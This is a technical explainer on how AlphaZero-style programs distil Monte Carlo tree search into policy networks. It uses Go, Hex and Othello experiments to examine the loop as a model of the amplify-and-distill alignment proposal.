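# Distilling tree search into policy networks: AlphaZero-style systems as a model of amplify-and-distill

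## What AlphaZero-style programs do and why they were compared to an alignment proposal

AlphaZero is a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. To choose a move, it combines a fast neural network, which suggests moves, with a slow search, which calls the network hundreds or thousands of times while exploring how the game might continue. The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network to suggest the search's moves directly, which makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. Several other programs use the same loop.

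The loop has drawn attention outside games because it resembles a proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The proposal is called iterated distillation and amplification, or amplify-and-distill. Paul Christiano, who proposed it, drew the comparison on 19 October 2017, one day after DeepMind announced AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. Most of the evidence on how well such a loop works comes from Go.

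### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points where the lines of a 19-by-19 grid cross. Stones never move, but they can be captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A single stone in the middle of the board has four liberties; in a corner it has two. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes all its stones at once, however many there are.

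Players also describe groups as alive or dead, although the basic rules need neither term. A group is alive if its owner can keep it on the board whatever the opponent does, and dead if the owner cannot save it, even if its stones are still on the board. The usual way to live is to enclose two separate empty spaces, known as eyes. An enemy stone placed in one eye has no liberties and captures nothing, because the other eye is still open, so it is removed immediately. If the group has only one eye, the opponent can surround it from outside and then fill the eye. Sometimes two groups without eyes enclose each other, and the outcome often depends on which runs out of liberties first. Judging whether a group is alive or dead therefore means predicting future play. A program has to make the same prediction, and a mistake about one large group can turn a won game into a lost one.

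A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player gets one point for every stone they have on the board and one for every empty intersection surrounded only by their stones. White, who moves second, gets a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points, and the half point prevents ties.

Human players usually agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Go programs mostly train under stricter rules by John Tromp and Bill Taylor, set out on Tromp's page *The game of Go*. In their basic form, these rules treat every stone left on the board after two consecutive passes as alive. Suppose Black has surrounded a large area with one dead white stone still inside. The empty points connected to that stone border both colours, so they count for neither player. Black has to capture the stone before the game ends or lose those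 points.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), which introduced AlphaGo Zero, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the program under Tromp–Taylor rules because human scoring is ambiguous when a game stops before the borders are settled. They scored their evaluation matches under Chinese rules. Such small differences matter later, because a program that plays excellently under the rules it trained on can still pass at the wrong moment under slightly different ones.

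### From a board to a move

A program could solve Go by checking every possible continuation, but there are far too many to check. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, estimates that a typical game has around 150 moves with about 250 choices each, which makes a tree of roughly 10^360 positions. A program can search only a tiny part of this tree, so it needs a way to choose which moves to explore and a way to judge a position without playing the game to the end.

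The policy network gives each legal move a probability in one pass, without looking ahead. The value network predicts who will win from the position. AlphaGo Zero and its successors combine the two into a single network with a shared body and two outputs, the move probabilities *p* and the value *v*.

AlphaZero-style programs use their networks in Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, with the current board as the root. Each pass down the tree is called a visit (or a "simulation" or "playout" in some papers), and the number of visits per move measures search effort. The policy network's probabilities are called the prior when the search uses them as its starting guess.

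The documentation for KataGo, an open-source AlphaZero-style Go program, includes a sample output that shows all of this for one move. Black began with two extra stones, a normal handicap against a stronger opponent. White played next to one of them, in the lower right, and Black answered. It is now White's turn.

Given the board, the network puts 89% of its probability on Q5, which continues the local fight. (Letters name the columns and numbers name the rows.) D4, a move against Black's other stone, gets 2%. Q16 and D16, which would claim empty corners, get under 1% each. The remaining 7% or so is spread over the rest of the board.

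The search then makes repeated visits, each starting at the root and choosing moves for both sides in turn until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. It adds that position, the network evaluates it once, and the search uses the resulting value to update the average for every move along the path. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the choice at each step as favouring moves with a high prior, a high average value and few visits so far. Early on, the search mostly follows the prior. As visits to Q5 accumulate, the search becomes more likely to try other moves.

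In the sample, the search tried D4 twice and the two empty corners once each. It estimated White's chance of winning at around 6% after any of these moves and 13% after Q5. Both chances are poor because Black started with two extra stones, but Q5 was clearly better, so the search kept returning to it. The search stopped at 500 visits, of which 495 went to Q5, four to the alternatives, and one to evaluating the starting position. A program playing for strength picks the most visited move, so White plays Q5.

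The policy network learns to copy the visit distribution, which is the share of visits that each move received at the root. Here the network gave Q5 89% and the search gave it 99%. If this had been a training game, 99% would have been the network's training target for Q5 in this position.

In this case the search favored the same move as the network, with a higher probability, but it can also favor a move that the network rated as unlikely. The best-known example comes from AlphaGo, the earlier DeepMind program that beat the top professional Lee Sedol in March 2016. Its policy network had learned by imitating strong human players, and it gave move 37 of the second game a probability of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo played the move anyway and won the game. An AlphaZero-style program would then train its network on the search's choice, so that the next search starts with a better guess.

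### Self-play and ratings

The training data come from self-play, in which the current program plays both sides. AlphaGo Zero started with random network weights, so its first moves were random. Over about three days it played 4.9 million games, using 1,600 visits (about 0.4 seconds) of search for each move. For every position in those games, the policy output learned to predict the search's visit distribution, and the value output learned to predict the winner. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the system, that each round makes the program only slightly stronger, but the games also improve, and so do the networks trained on them.

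Researchers track progress with Elo ratings, a scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the standard formula puts the stronger player's chance of winning at 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). Players with equal ratings each win half their games, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, and a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss.

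Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against human professionals when they calculated these ratings, because ratings based only on games between programs of the same family come out unrealistically high. The scale also reduces a player's strength to one number, so it can't represent a weak player who reliably beats one particular strong player. Researchers have since trained Go programs of this kind.

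### The programs

AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) learned Go from self-play alone and won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaZero (December 2017) is a more general version of that algorithm. Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained a separate copy for each of chess, shogi and Go, and within 24 hours each one had beaten a world-champion program at its game.

DeepMind did not release either program, so most outside research relies on open-source relatives. Leela Zero, begun in late 2017, is a close reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero. Its developers estimated that repeating DeepMind's training on ordinary hardware would take about 1,700 years, and they asked volunteers to share the work on their own computers. David Wu first described another program, KataGo, in 2019. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020), KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo,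 Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, using about a fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's computation. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) calls it the strongest open-source Go program descended from AlphaZero. KataGo is well suited to experiments that compare the network with the search because anyone can download its networks and run them with any number of visits, including almost none.

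### The alignment proposal

Amplify-and-distill responds to a dilemma in training an AI assistant to do its job better than any human could. Developers could reward the system for good results and let it find its own methods. This can produce superhuman abilities, but it is hard to write down a reward that captures everything people care about, and a powerful system may score well in ways nobody wanted. Developers could instead train the system to imitate a careful human. That is safer, but an imitator has no obvious way to become much better than the person it imitates.

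The proposal is meant to exceed human performance while keeping most of the safety of imitation. It begins with a human, H, and a model, A₀, that has learned to do the job roughly as H would. One copy of A₀ is no better than H, but it is fast, and H can run many copies. H might ask one to find a meeting time, another to check the budget and a third to draft a letter, and then combine the results. Together, H and the copies make better decisions than either could alone, though this takes more time and computation. This step, called amplification, uses a fast model many times in a slower process that makes better decisions than a single call to the model.

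Next, the developers train a new model, A₁, to give the answers of that whole team directly. This is distillation. A₁ is about as fast as A₀ but more capable, so H can lead a team of A₁ copies, and that team trains A₂. In symbols:

A₍ₜ₊₁₎ = Distill(Amplify(H, A₍ₜ₎))

The hope is that alignment carries over from each round to the next. If A₀ does what H wants, then a team of such models under H's direction should too, and so should a model that has learned only to copy the team. For this to work, amplification must not produce a badly behaved team from well-behaved models, and distillation must not lose anything important or add behaviour that the team never showed. People must also be able to keep getting more out of better assistants in every round.

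In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano presented AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept for this strategy. The parts correspond as follows:

| Amplify-and-distill | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|
| Fast model | The pair of networks: policy (*p*) and value (*v*) |
| Amplification | MCTS guided by both networks, plus playing the game out to see who wins |
| Distillation | Supervised training: *p* learns to predict the search's choice, *v* learns to predict the winner |
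| Next round | The same search with the updated networks |

Christiano was interested in where the loop ends up. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a reward, and nobody knows how to write a reward that faithfully tracks human values. AlphaGo Zero's loop can instead be described as repeatedly applying a procedure that improves a policy, moving toward a fixed point, which is a policy that the procedure no longer changes. Christiano argued that if researchers found an improvement procedure that also preserved alignment, they could substitute it for tree search and run the same algorithm. He did not suggest tree search itself for that role, because he thought using MCTS to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, whereas letting a roughly aligned model "think longer" might. Readers of the post soon raised differences between Go and alignment, such as the fact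 that every game of Go produces a winner.

Even if the comparison has limits, game programs let researchers measure things that the proposal has to assume, such as how faithfully the network copies the search. Researchers can give the same position to the network alone and to the full search and see where the answers differ. Faithful distillation requires the fast model to act as the slow process would on every input it may meet, including strange ones that an opponent sets up on purpose, so agreement on typical self-play positions is not enough.

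The other question is whether self-play eventually exposes errors that the network and the search share, or whether training can stabilize with those errors still in place. If the network evaluates a doomed group of stones as alive, a search built on that network may make the same mistake. The training target then contains the error, the network learns it, and the next search starts from it. Comparing the network with the search would not reveal the error, because the two agree.

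## How tree search improves on the network that guides it

A game program can often find a better move than its usual one by playing out possible continuations for both sides. In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (1996, posted online in 2025), Gerald Tesauro of IBM and Gregory Galperin of MIT measured how much this helps in backgammon. They started with a program, which they called the base player, and kept it unchanged throughout. Their new program had the base player finish the game many times after each legal move, with different dice rolls, and then chose the move with the best average result.

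The opponent was TD-Gammon, a strong neural-network program playing without lookahead. A backgammon game is worth one to three points, and a simple network at the level of a poor intermediate player lost to TD-Gammon by an average of 0.52 points per game. With playouts, the same network lost by only 0.01, which made the two about even. Tesauro and Galperin then added random noise to the network's evaluations, weakening it to roughly the level of a human beginner. Playouts still cut its average loss from 0.65 points per game to 0.02. They even helped a program that moved at random, reducing the average number of points its moves gave away on 800 test positions from 0.330 to 0.131.

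Choosing one move took about a million decisions by the base player, so for larger and slower networks, Tesauro and Galperin stopped each playout after 7 or 11 steps and used the network's estimate of the position instead of the final result. TD-Gammon's average loss fell from 0.0120 to 0.0018 points per move, although the second figure may be too low because the same network had produced the grades. Tesauro and Galperin also noted that the shortened playouts were somewhat less accurate than full ones would have been, presumably because the network's estimates were biased.

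AlphaGo Zero takes this shortcut further by using no playouts in its search, so nearly every value in the tree comes from the value network.

### One search, step by step

For every move from every position in the tree, the program stores four numbers: the prior *P*, the number of visits *n*, the total *W* of the values those visits returned, and their average, *Q* = *W*/*n*. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. A value of 0 means an even game, and 0.6 means an 80% chance of winning.

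**Selection.** At every position on the way down the tree, the program picks the move with the highest score under the PUCT rule (roughly, "predictor plus upper confidence bound, applied to trees"):

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here *N* is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. *Q*(a) favours moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus, which is larger for moves with a high prior. Each visit to a move increases *n*(a), which shrinks that move's bonus. √*N* grows with visits to any move, so the bonus slowly rises for moves the search isn't choosing. The constant *c* sets how much the program explores. Silver and colleagues tuned their search settings automatically for playing strength.

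**Expansion and evaluation.** When the search reaches a position new to the tree, called a leaf, the network outputs priors for the available moves and a value, *v*. AlphaGo Zero randomly rotates or reflects the board before passing it to the network, since neither change affects the rules of Go. If the game has ended at the leaf, the search uses the actual result instead of *v*.

The next step is **backup**. For each move on the path, the program adds one to *n* and adds *v* to *W*, reversing the sign of *v* for the other player's moves because a good position for White is a bad one for Black.

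These averages are useful because the visits concentrate on good replies. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) gives a small one-player example. Going left ends the game with a reward of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, between rewards of −3 and 2. If the policy gives both of these options equal probability, the estimated value of going right is (−3 + 2)/2 = −0.5, so left seems better. But searching the second choice soon puts almost all the weight on the 2. The estimate for going right rises to about 1.98, and the search correctly favors going right.

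For the first 30 moves of a self-play game, AlphaGo Zero picks each move at random, with probability proportional to how often the search visited it. This makes the games more varied. After that, it plays the most visited move. After each move, it keeps the part of the tree below the move it played and starts the next search from there.

### What makes this a policy improvement

In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to moves. The network's output and the visit distribution are both policies. *Simulation-based Search* (Silver and Barreto, 2022) defines an improvement operator as a procedure that takes a policy and the true values of its moves, and returns a policy that is at least as good everywhere. The new policy must be strictly better somewhere unless the original was already optimal.

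Silver and colleagues called AlphaGo Zero's search a "powerful policy improvement operator" because it usually selects much stronger moves than the network alone. The search does this in practice, but the PUCT rule does not guarantee it. Silver and Barreto describe AlphaZero's operator as heuristic and suggest that a more principled one could replace it.

In theory, if a program shifts probability toward moves with higher true values in every position, its new policy will be at least as good as the old one. A move's true value here is how well the program does if it makes that move and then follows its current policy. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) call this kind of shift greedification in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*. Greedification can also use estimated values, but then the guarantee applies only to the estimates, and the new policy may not actually be better.

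So the search can fail either because visits don't shift toward the moves with higher values or because the values are wrong.

### The formula that the visits approximate

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what the PUCT rule is computing. They showed that the visit distribution approximates the policy *y* that maximises

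q·y − λ KL(prior, y)

The first term, *q·y*, is the average value of the moves when the program chooses them with the probabilities in *y*. Maximizing this term alone would put all the probability on the move with the highest value. The second term penalizes differences between *y* and the prior. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence here is the sum over all moves of prior(a) · log(prior(a)/y(a)). It is zero when the two policies match, and it grows without limit as *y* approaches zero for any move to which the prior gives a nonzero probability, so every such move keeps some probability.

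The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. In AlphaZero's search, λ is *c*√*N* divided by the sum of *N* and the number of legal moves, which is close to *c*/√*N* once there are many visits. The search therefore stays near the network's prior at first and relies more on the values it has found as visits increase.

The solution follows from a simple condition. At the best *y*, moving a little probability from one move to another cannot help, so the marginal gain must be the same for every move. Calling that common number α gives

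q(a) + λ · prior(a) / y(a) = α

and therefore

y(a) = λ · prior(a) / (α − q(a))

where α is the number, larger than any of the values, that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Frankston and Howard point out that the left side of the first equation is essentially the PUCT score, with *y*(a) in place of the move's share of visits. This explains why the search approaches the solution. It always visits the move with the highest score, and each visit lowers that move's exploration bonus. Over time the scores level out, and the solution is the policy that makes them exactly equal.

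Grill and colleagues also showed that if the values stay fixed during the search, no move's share differs from the solution by more than (*k* − 1)/(*k* + *N*), where *k* is the number of legal moves. (They count one extra visit per move to avoid dividing by zero.) With three moves and 100 visits, the gap is at most about two percentage points.

The exact solution's average value is at least as high as the prior's, as measured by the values it uses. The prior is one of the candidates for *y* and has zero penalty, so the solution must score at least as well as the prior even after its own penalty is subtracted.

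### An example with three moves

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C. The network gives A by far the highest probability and C only 5%, but C is the best move. Let λ be 0.2. The table shows the solution in two cases, one where the search has the correct value for C and one where the value network's estimate for C is wrong.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
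| Correct values | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Resulting policy | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Values with C misjudged | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Resulting policy | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

With the correct values, α is about 0.617. C's probability is then 0.2 × 0.05 / (0.617 − 0.6), or about 0.57. C, to which the network gave little probability, is now the most probable move, and the average value rises from 0.175 under the prior to about 0.42. A network trained to copy this result would give C much more probability in similar positions.

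When C is misjudged, α is about 0.398 and C's probability falls to less than 2%, so the network would learn to play its best move even less often. The new policy is still better on average. Measured by the correct values, it is worth about 0.21, compared with 0.175 for the prior, because probability has moved from A to B. A program can therefore keep getting stronger while it becomes less likely to find a particular good move.

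### Too few visits

In the table, the search already has a value for every move. A real search has to visit a move to get its value, and it may not visit a move with a low prior for a long time.

Applying the PUCT rule to the same example shows this. The calculation uses *c* = 1, returns the correct value on every visit, and gives unvisited moves a value of 0. After 25 visits, when λ is about 0.2, A has received 11, B has received 14 and C has received none. C gets its first visit only on the 52nd. Its value of 0.6 then raises its score so much that it receives every visit for a while, and after 200 visits the counts for A, B and C are 19, 32 and 149. If training had used searches of only 25 visits, the target for C, the best move, would have been zero.

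AlphaGo Zero reduces this risk during self-play by adding noise to the priors at the root. Each adjusted prior is 75% the network's probability and 25% random noise, which falls mostly on a few moves. If all the noise fell on C, its prior would rise from 0.05 to about 0.29, and the search would try it on the third visit. Silver and colleagues added the noise so that the search could try any move and still reject the bad ones. But the noise doesn't guarantee an improvement, and it can make the result worse when the network's policy was already optimal.

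Grill and colleagues identified three problems with using visit counts when the budget is small:

- When the search discovers a strong move, the counts take time to catch up. In the example, the formula would give C about 70% as soon as its first visit revealed its value, but at that point C has one visit out of 52.
- Counts can express only coarse fractions. With five visits, every move's share is a multiple of 20%.
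- A move that the search never visits cannot gain probability, even if it is the best one.

They tested the exact solution as a replacement for visit counts in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of the game instead of being given the rules. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, the new version learned faster and reached much higher scores with 5 visits per move. With about 24 visits or more, the two performed similarly. At 5 visits, most of the gain came from using the exact solution as the training target, which suggests that the coarse counts had been poor targets. At 50 visits, changing the training target made no noticeable difference, and the gain that remained was smaller and came from using the solution to choose moves inside the tree.

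### Gumbel AlphaZero

The exact solution still needs a value for each move, which is a problem when there are more moves than visits. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) shows that an obvious approach, searching only the most probable moves, can make the program play worse even when every value it finds is correct. Suppose there are three moves with values 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Choosing at random from the network's policy earns 0.2 on average. A search that uses two visits to examine the two most probable moves, then plays the better one, earns 0 every time.

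The solution is to choose at random which moves to examine. For each move, the program takes the logarithm of the probability the network gives it and adds a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution. The move with the highest total is then a random draw from the network's policy, and the top two or top ten are draws from the same policy without repeats.

The program evaluates each candidate and adds a bonus to its total, with larger bonuses for higher-valued moves. It then plays the candidate with the highest new total. Because both steps use the same random numbers, the bonus can only switch the choice to a move of equal or higher value. The program therefore does at least as well as a random draw from the network's policy, whichever random numbers come up. In the example above, two candidates will include the third move about 49% of the time. If the bonus is large enough, the average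 result rises from 0.2 to about 0.49.

For larger budgets, Danihelka and colleagues combined this with Sequential Halving. With 200 visits and 16 candidates, the search gives each candidate about three visits and drops the worse half. It then gives the remaining eight about six visits each, and continues until one is left. Danihelka and colleagues also changed the training target so that a move without a visit receives the estimated average value of the current policy. This way, training doesn't favour or penalise a move just because it was unvisited.

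On 9-by-9 Go, which has 82 possible moves including the pass, ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer visits per move. Gumbel MuZero, which uses the new search, learned reliably with two. The advantage disappeared with more visits, as the theory would suggest. On the full 19-by-19 board with 400 visits, Gumbel MuZero matched or slightly exceeded the original MuZero, and Gumbel AlphaZero performed about as well as the original AlphaZero in chess. Using fewer visits also sped up training on the 9-by-9 board, where each step was 11 times faster with 16 visits than with 200, and 24 times faster with four.

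### Computing the solution throughout the tree

Frankston and Howard use the formula from Grill and colleagues for speed. Ordinary MCTS mostly has to make one visit at a time, because each result affects where the next visit goes. This is inefficient on graphics processors, which work best when they evaluate many positions together.

A method called RMCTS divides the visits in advance. At each position, it uses one visit for the network's evaluation and divides the rest among the moves in proportion to the priors, then does the same at the next level. The processor can evaluate all the positions at a given depth in one batch. Once it has the values, the program works backward from the leaves, computing *y* at each position and using it to average the values below. A move can therefore receive 5% of the visits and still end up with most of the probability.

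In Othello, searching a single position with 2,048 visits took 14 milliseconds, 57 times faster than ordinary MCTS, which took 790. The speedup was smaller when both methods searched 64 positions at once, as they would during training, and ranged from about 3 to 7 times in Othello.

RMCTS gains this speed by giving up the ability to redirect its search when it finds something promising. In 64 games of Othello with 256 visits for each side, it lost to ordinary MCTS by an average of 4.0 discs. With 512 visits against 256, it won by an average of 7.2 discs and took only 178 milliseconds per game, compared with 2.3 seconds for MCTS. Frankston and Howard found that networks trained with RMCTS matched those trained with ordinary MCTS in about a third of the time. They tested RMCTS on Connect-4, Dots-and-Boxes and Othello, all much smaller games than Go. RMCTS also relies more heavily on the prior.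 A move whose prior is far below one in *N* usually gets no visits, which makes its probability in the result zero.

### Wrong values at the leaves

All of these methods make better use of the values the search has found, but they cannot detect a wrong value from the number alone.

In the three-move example, extra visits can make the mistake worse, because a longer search gives more weight to its value estimates whether or not they are correct. With 100 times as many visits, λ falls from 0.2 to 0.02. If the values are correct, C's probability rises from 57% to about 96%. If the search still values C at −0.2, C's probability falls from just under 2% to about 0.2%.

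In practice, extra visits can also correct the values. The network may misjudge the position right after C, but the advantage may be obvious a few moves later. If the search reaches those later positions, their values will raise the average for C. But the search has to visit C to reach them, and C's low value delays those visits. With the PUCT rule and *c* = 1, the search would still try C for the first time on its 52nd visit. If that visit returned −0.2, C would not get another until the search had made more than 400 visits in total.

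Even a search that used its visits perfectly would be limited by the value estimates at its leaves. Oren and colleagues analyse the best improvement a program can make when it may change its policy only in a limited set of positions. If play cannot return to that set after leaving it, this is equivalent to solving a smaller game that ends when play leaves the set, with the value of the resulting position as the final score. A search tree is a small game of this kind. In AlphaZero, the value network supplies most of the final scores, so errors in its estimates can make a perfect solution to the smaller game a mistake in the real one.

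Oren and colleagues also propose a way to reduce the damage from unreliable values. Existing versions of Gumbel AlphaZero apply one level of trust to all the values at a position. Their new rule sets it separately for each move:

y(a) ∝ prior(a) · exp( w(a) · A(a) / β )

*A*(a) is the move's estimated advantage over the average move under the current policy. The constant β limits how far the policy can change in one step. The weight *w*(a) is close to 1 when the estimate is reliable and close to 0 when it is very uncertain. A move with an uncertain value therefore keeps roughly the probability the network gave it. In the example, a single bad result for C would do less to push its probability below 5%.

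In Go and chess, they estimated the uncertainty of a move's value from its number of visits, and the rule gave more weight to the values of moves with more visits. On 9-by-9 Go, averaged over five training runs, the new rule was 108 Elo points stronger than standard Gumbel AlphaZero, equivalent to winning about 65% of games. They also tried adding a network output that predicts a separate value for every move, including those the search hasn't visited. This addition made standard Gumbel AlphaZero weaker but improved the new rule, whose lead grew to 277 points, or about 83% of games. In a separate comparison where every search used the same trained network, the new rule with the extra output was the strongest at every budget tested, in both 9-by-9 Go and chess.

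The derivation assumes that the errors are random, independent from move to move and zero on average. If so, more visits make an estimate more accurate. But the visits below a move all use the same value network, and if its estimates are wrong for a certain kind of position, the error may recur at every leaf where that kind of position appears. More visits then make the average steadier without making it more accurate, and a rule that relies on visit counts will treat it as more reliable.

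Oren and colleagues ran into a related problem when they trained the extra output. A move often receives many visits partly because its first few values happened to be too high. They call this a winner's curse and note that, unlike random error, it does not shrink in proportion to the number of visits. They therefore gave heavily visited moves less weight in training than the usual statistical formula would. This limits how strongly the network learns from an inflated value, but it does not identify which values are inflated.

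## How the network is trained to copy the search, and how the loop compounds

A search improves only the current move. After playing it, the program discards most of the tree, along with most of what the search found. For the program to get better over time, training has to put some of those findings into the network's weights, where they can also help in positions that no search has examined.

AlphaGo Zero did this in 2017, and so did a program for the board game Hex. Anthony, Tian and Barber developed the Hex program's training loop independently of DeepMind and called it expert iteration (*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, 2017). Their terms come from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying someone who can already do it. The search is the expert and the network is the apprentice. In ordinary imitation learning the expert never changes,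 which limits how good the apprentice can become. Expert iteration instead builds a new expert around the latest apprentice in every round.

### Expert iteration, line by line

In the eight-line algorithm, π̂ is the apprentice (the network playing alone), π* is the expert (a search that uses the network), and the subscript is the round number.

1. Start with an initial apprentice, π̂₀. It can be random.
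2. Build the first expert, π*₀, by letting π̂₀ guide a tree search.
3. For each round *i* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, do lines 4 to 7.
4. Let the apprentice π̂ᵢ₋₁ play against itself, and collect a set of positions from its games.
5. Run the expert π*ᵢ₋₁ on each of these positions, and store the position together with the expert's answer.
6. Train a new apprentice, π̂ᵢ, to predict the expert's answers.
7. Build a new expert, π*ᵢ, by letting π̂ᵢ guide the search.
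8. Go back to line 4 for the next round.

In amplify-and-distill terms, lines 2 and 7 are Amplify and line 6 is Distill. Line 5 takes most of the running time because a search is orders of magnitude slower than a single network evaluation.

The apprentice network's improvement in each round depends on how much stronger the expert search is than the network it uses, and on how much of that advantage the new network learns. Suppose the search is 300 Elo points stronger than its network, and the new network recovers two thirds of the difference. The new network is then 200 points stronger than the old one, and the next search uses it. If the search is no stronger than its network, or the new network recovers none of the difference, improvement stops.

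The basic version trains each network only on the latest round of data. Anthony and colleagues also tried an online version, which keeps the search results from earlier rounds. It needs fewer new searches per round, so the network and the search can improve each other more often.

### The AlphaGo Zero loss

For every position in a self-play game, AlphaGo Zero stores the board, the visit distribution π, and the result *z*, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, so that its move probabilities *p* and value *v* reduce a single number, the loss:

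l = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The middle term trains the network to copy the search. It is the cross-entropy between the search's visit distribution and the network's probabilities, and it is large when the network gives a low probability to a move that the search visited often. In the three-move example from the previous section, the network gave moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the improved policy was 0.27, 0.16 and 0.57. The cross-entropy is then about 2.03, of which about 1.71 comes from C. If the network copied the target exactly, the cross-entropy would fall to about 0.97. This minimum is the entropy of the target itself, which is zero only if the target puts all its probability on one move.

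Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly making small changes to the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. For the cross-entropy term, the push on each move's raw score is proportional to π(a) − p(a). In the example, this difference is +0.52 for C, −0.43 for A and −0.09 for B. The network uses the same weights in every position, so a step that raises C here also changes the probabilities elsewhere. This lets the network apply what a search found to similar positions, but it can also make the network wrong in positions that only look similar.

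The first term, (*z* − *v*)², is the squared error of the predicted result. Each game has only one result, so the target is noisy, and the network does best by predicting the average. If the player to move wins 60% of the games that pass through positions of a certain kind and loses the other 40%, the loss is lowest at *v* = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The value network therefore learns the average result when the current program plays both sides, which may differ from the result under perfect play.

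The last term, usually called weight decay, adds a small penalty for large weights. Silver and colleagues included it to prevent overfitting, where a network memorises its training examples and does poorly on new ones. During the three-day run they updated the weights 700,000 times, each time using 2,048 positions from recent games.

### Copying the chosen move or the visit distribution

One way to copy the search is to train the network to predict the move the search plays. Anthony and colleagues compared this with training it to predict the search's visit distribution.

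They used Hex on a 9-by-9 board of hexagonal cells. Two players take turns placing stones, which never move. Black tries to connect the north and south edges with an unbroken chain, and White tries to connect the west and east edges. The game can't end in a draw.

The expert in this experiment was an ordinary tree search with no neural network. It made 10,000 visits per move and judged positions by finishing games with random moves. Anthony and colleagues collected 100,000 positions, taking only one from each game because neighbouring positions are alike, and ran the search on each. They trained two networks on these positions. One learned from the chosen move alone, with the loss −log *p*(chosen move). The other learned from the full visit distribution, with the same cross-entropy that AlphaGo Zero uses.

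The two networks predicted the search's move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% for the one trained on chosen moves and 47.7% for the one trained on visit distributions. But when each network played its own most probable move, the one trained on visit distributions was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to winning about 57% of games.

Prediction error counts every mismatch between the network's move and the search's equally, even though some mismatches matter more than others. Suppose the search divides its visits 51% to 49% between two moves in one position and 95% to 5% in another. Choosing the less visited move probably matters little in the first position, but it may lose the game in the second.

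The chosen-move loss has the same problem. If the network gives the search's preferred move 10% and the other move 90%, the loss is 2.30 in both positions. With the visit distribution as the target, the loss is 1.23 in the close position and 2.19 in the clear one. Subtracting the loss that even a perfect copy would have widens the difference, leaving 0.53 and 1.99. Training on visits therefore pushes the network hardest where the search had a strong preference. It also keeps information about moves the search did not play, which matters because the next search will use the network's probabilities for those moves too.

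In two other comparisons, Silver and colleagues found that the program that predicted human moves better was the weaker player. They first trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design to imitate human players. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating the resulting player within 24 hours of starting to train. In the second comparison, merging the policy and value networks into one slightly lowered accuracy on professional games but made the program about 600 Elo points stronger, partly because running one network takes less computation than running two. Both comparisons measured accuracy against human moves, so they are weaker evidence about copying a search than the Hex experiment is.

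Prediction accuracy is therefore a poor measure of faithful distillation. A network can disagree with the search in nearly half of all positions and still play almost as well, if the moves they choose are of similar value. Even 99% agreement can leave a network useless if the other 1% of positions are the ones that decide games. The visit-based loss is a better measure because it reflects the search's preferences among moves, but it is averaged over the training positions, so a rare kind of position contributes little to it however badly the network handles it. It also treats the search's preferences as correct even when they are mistaken.

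### DAgger: learning from the apprentice's own positions

The apprentice can also fail because it reaches positions that the expert never did. If all the training positions come from the expert's games, the apprentice learns what to do after good moves. When it plays alone, it eventually makes a move the expert would not have made. It has had little practice with the positions that follow, so its next move is more likely to be wrong too. Even a small error rate adds up over a long game. If each move has a 1% chance of taking the apprentice into unfamiliar positions, the chance that this happens within 100 moves is about 63%.

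DAgger, an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, addresses this by changing where the positions come from. The apprentice plays, the expert labels the positions that came up with the moves it would have made, and the next round of training uses these new examples along with the old ones. The apprentice thus learns what the expert would do in the positions that its own mistakes lead to. Online expert iteration does the same but also improves the expert, and it would reduce to DAgger if the search stayed fixed.

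In the Hex experiment, the first 100,000 positions came from games played by a weaker version of the search, with 1,000 visits per move. Anthony and colleagues then added three batches of 100,000, each from games played by the latest network, and had the full search label them. The final network was 120 Elo points stronger than the one trained on the first batch alone, enough to win about two games in three against it. But it also had four times as much data. Without a network trained on 400,000 positions from the search's games, it is hard to know how much of the gain came from using positions from the network's games and how much came from having more data.

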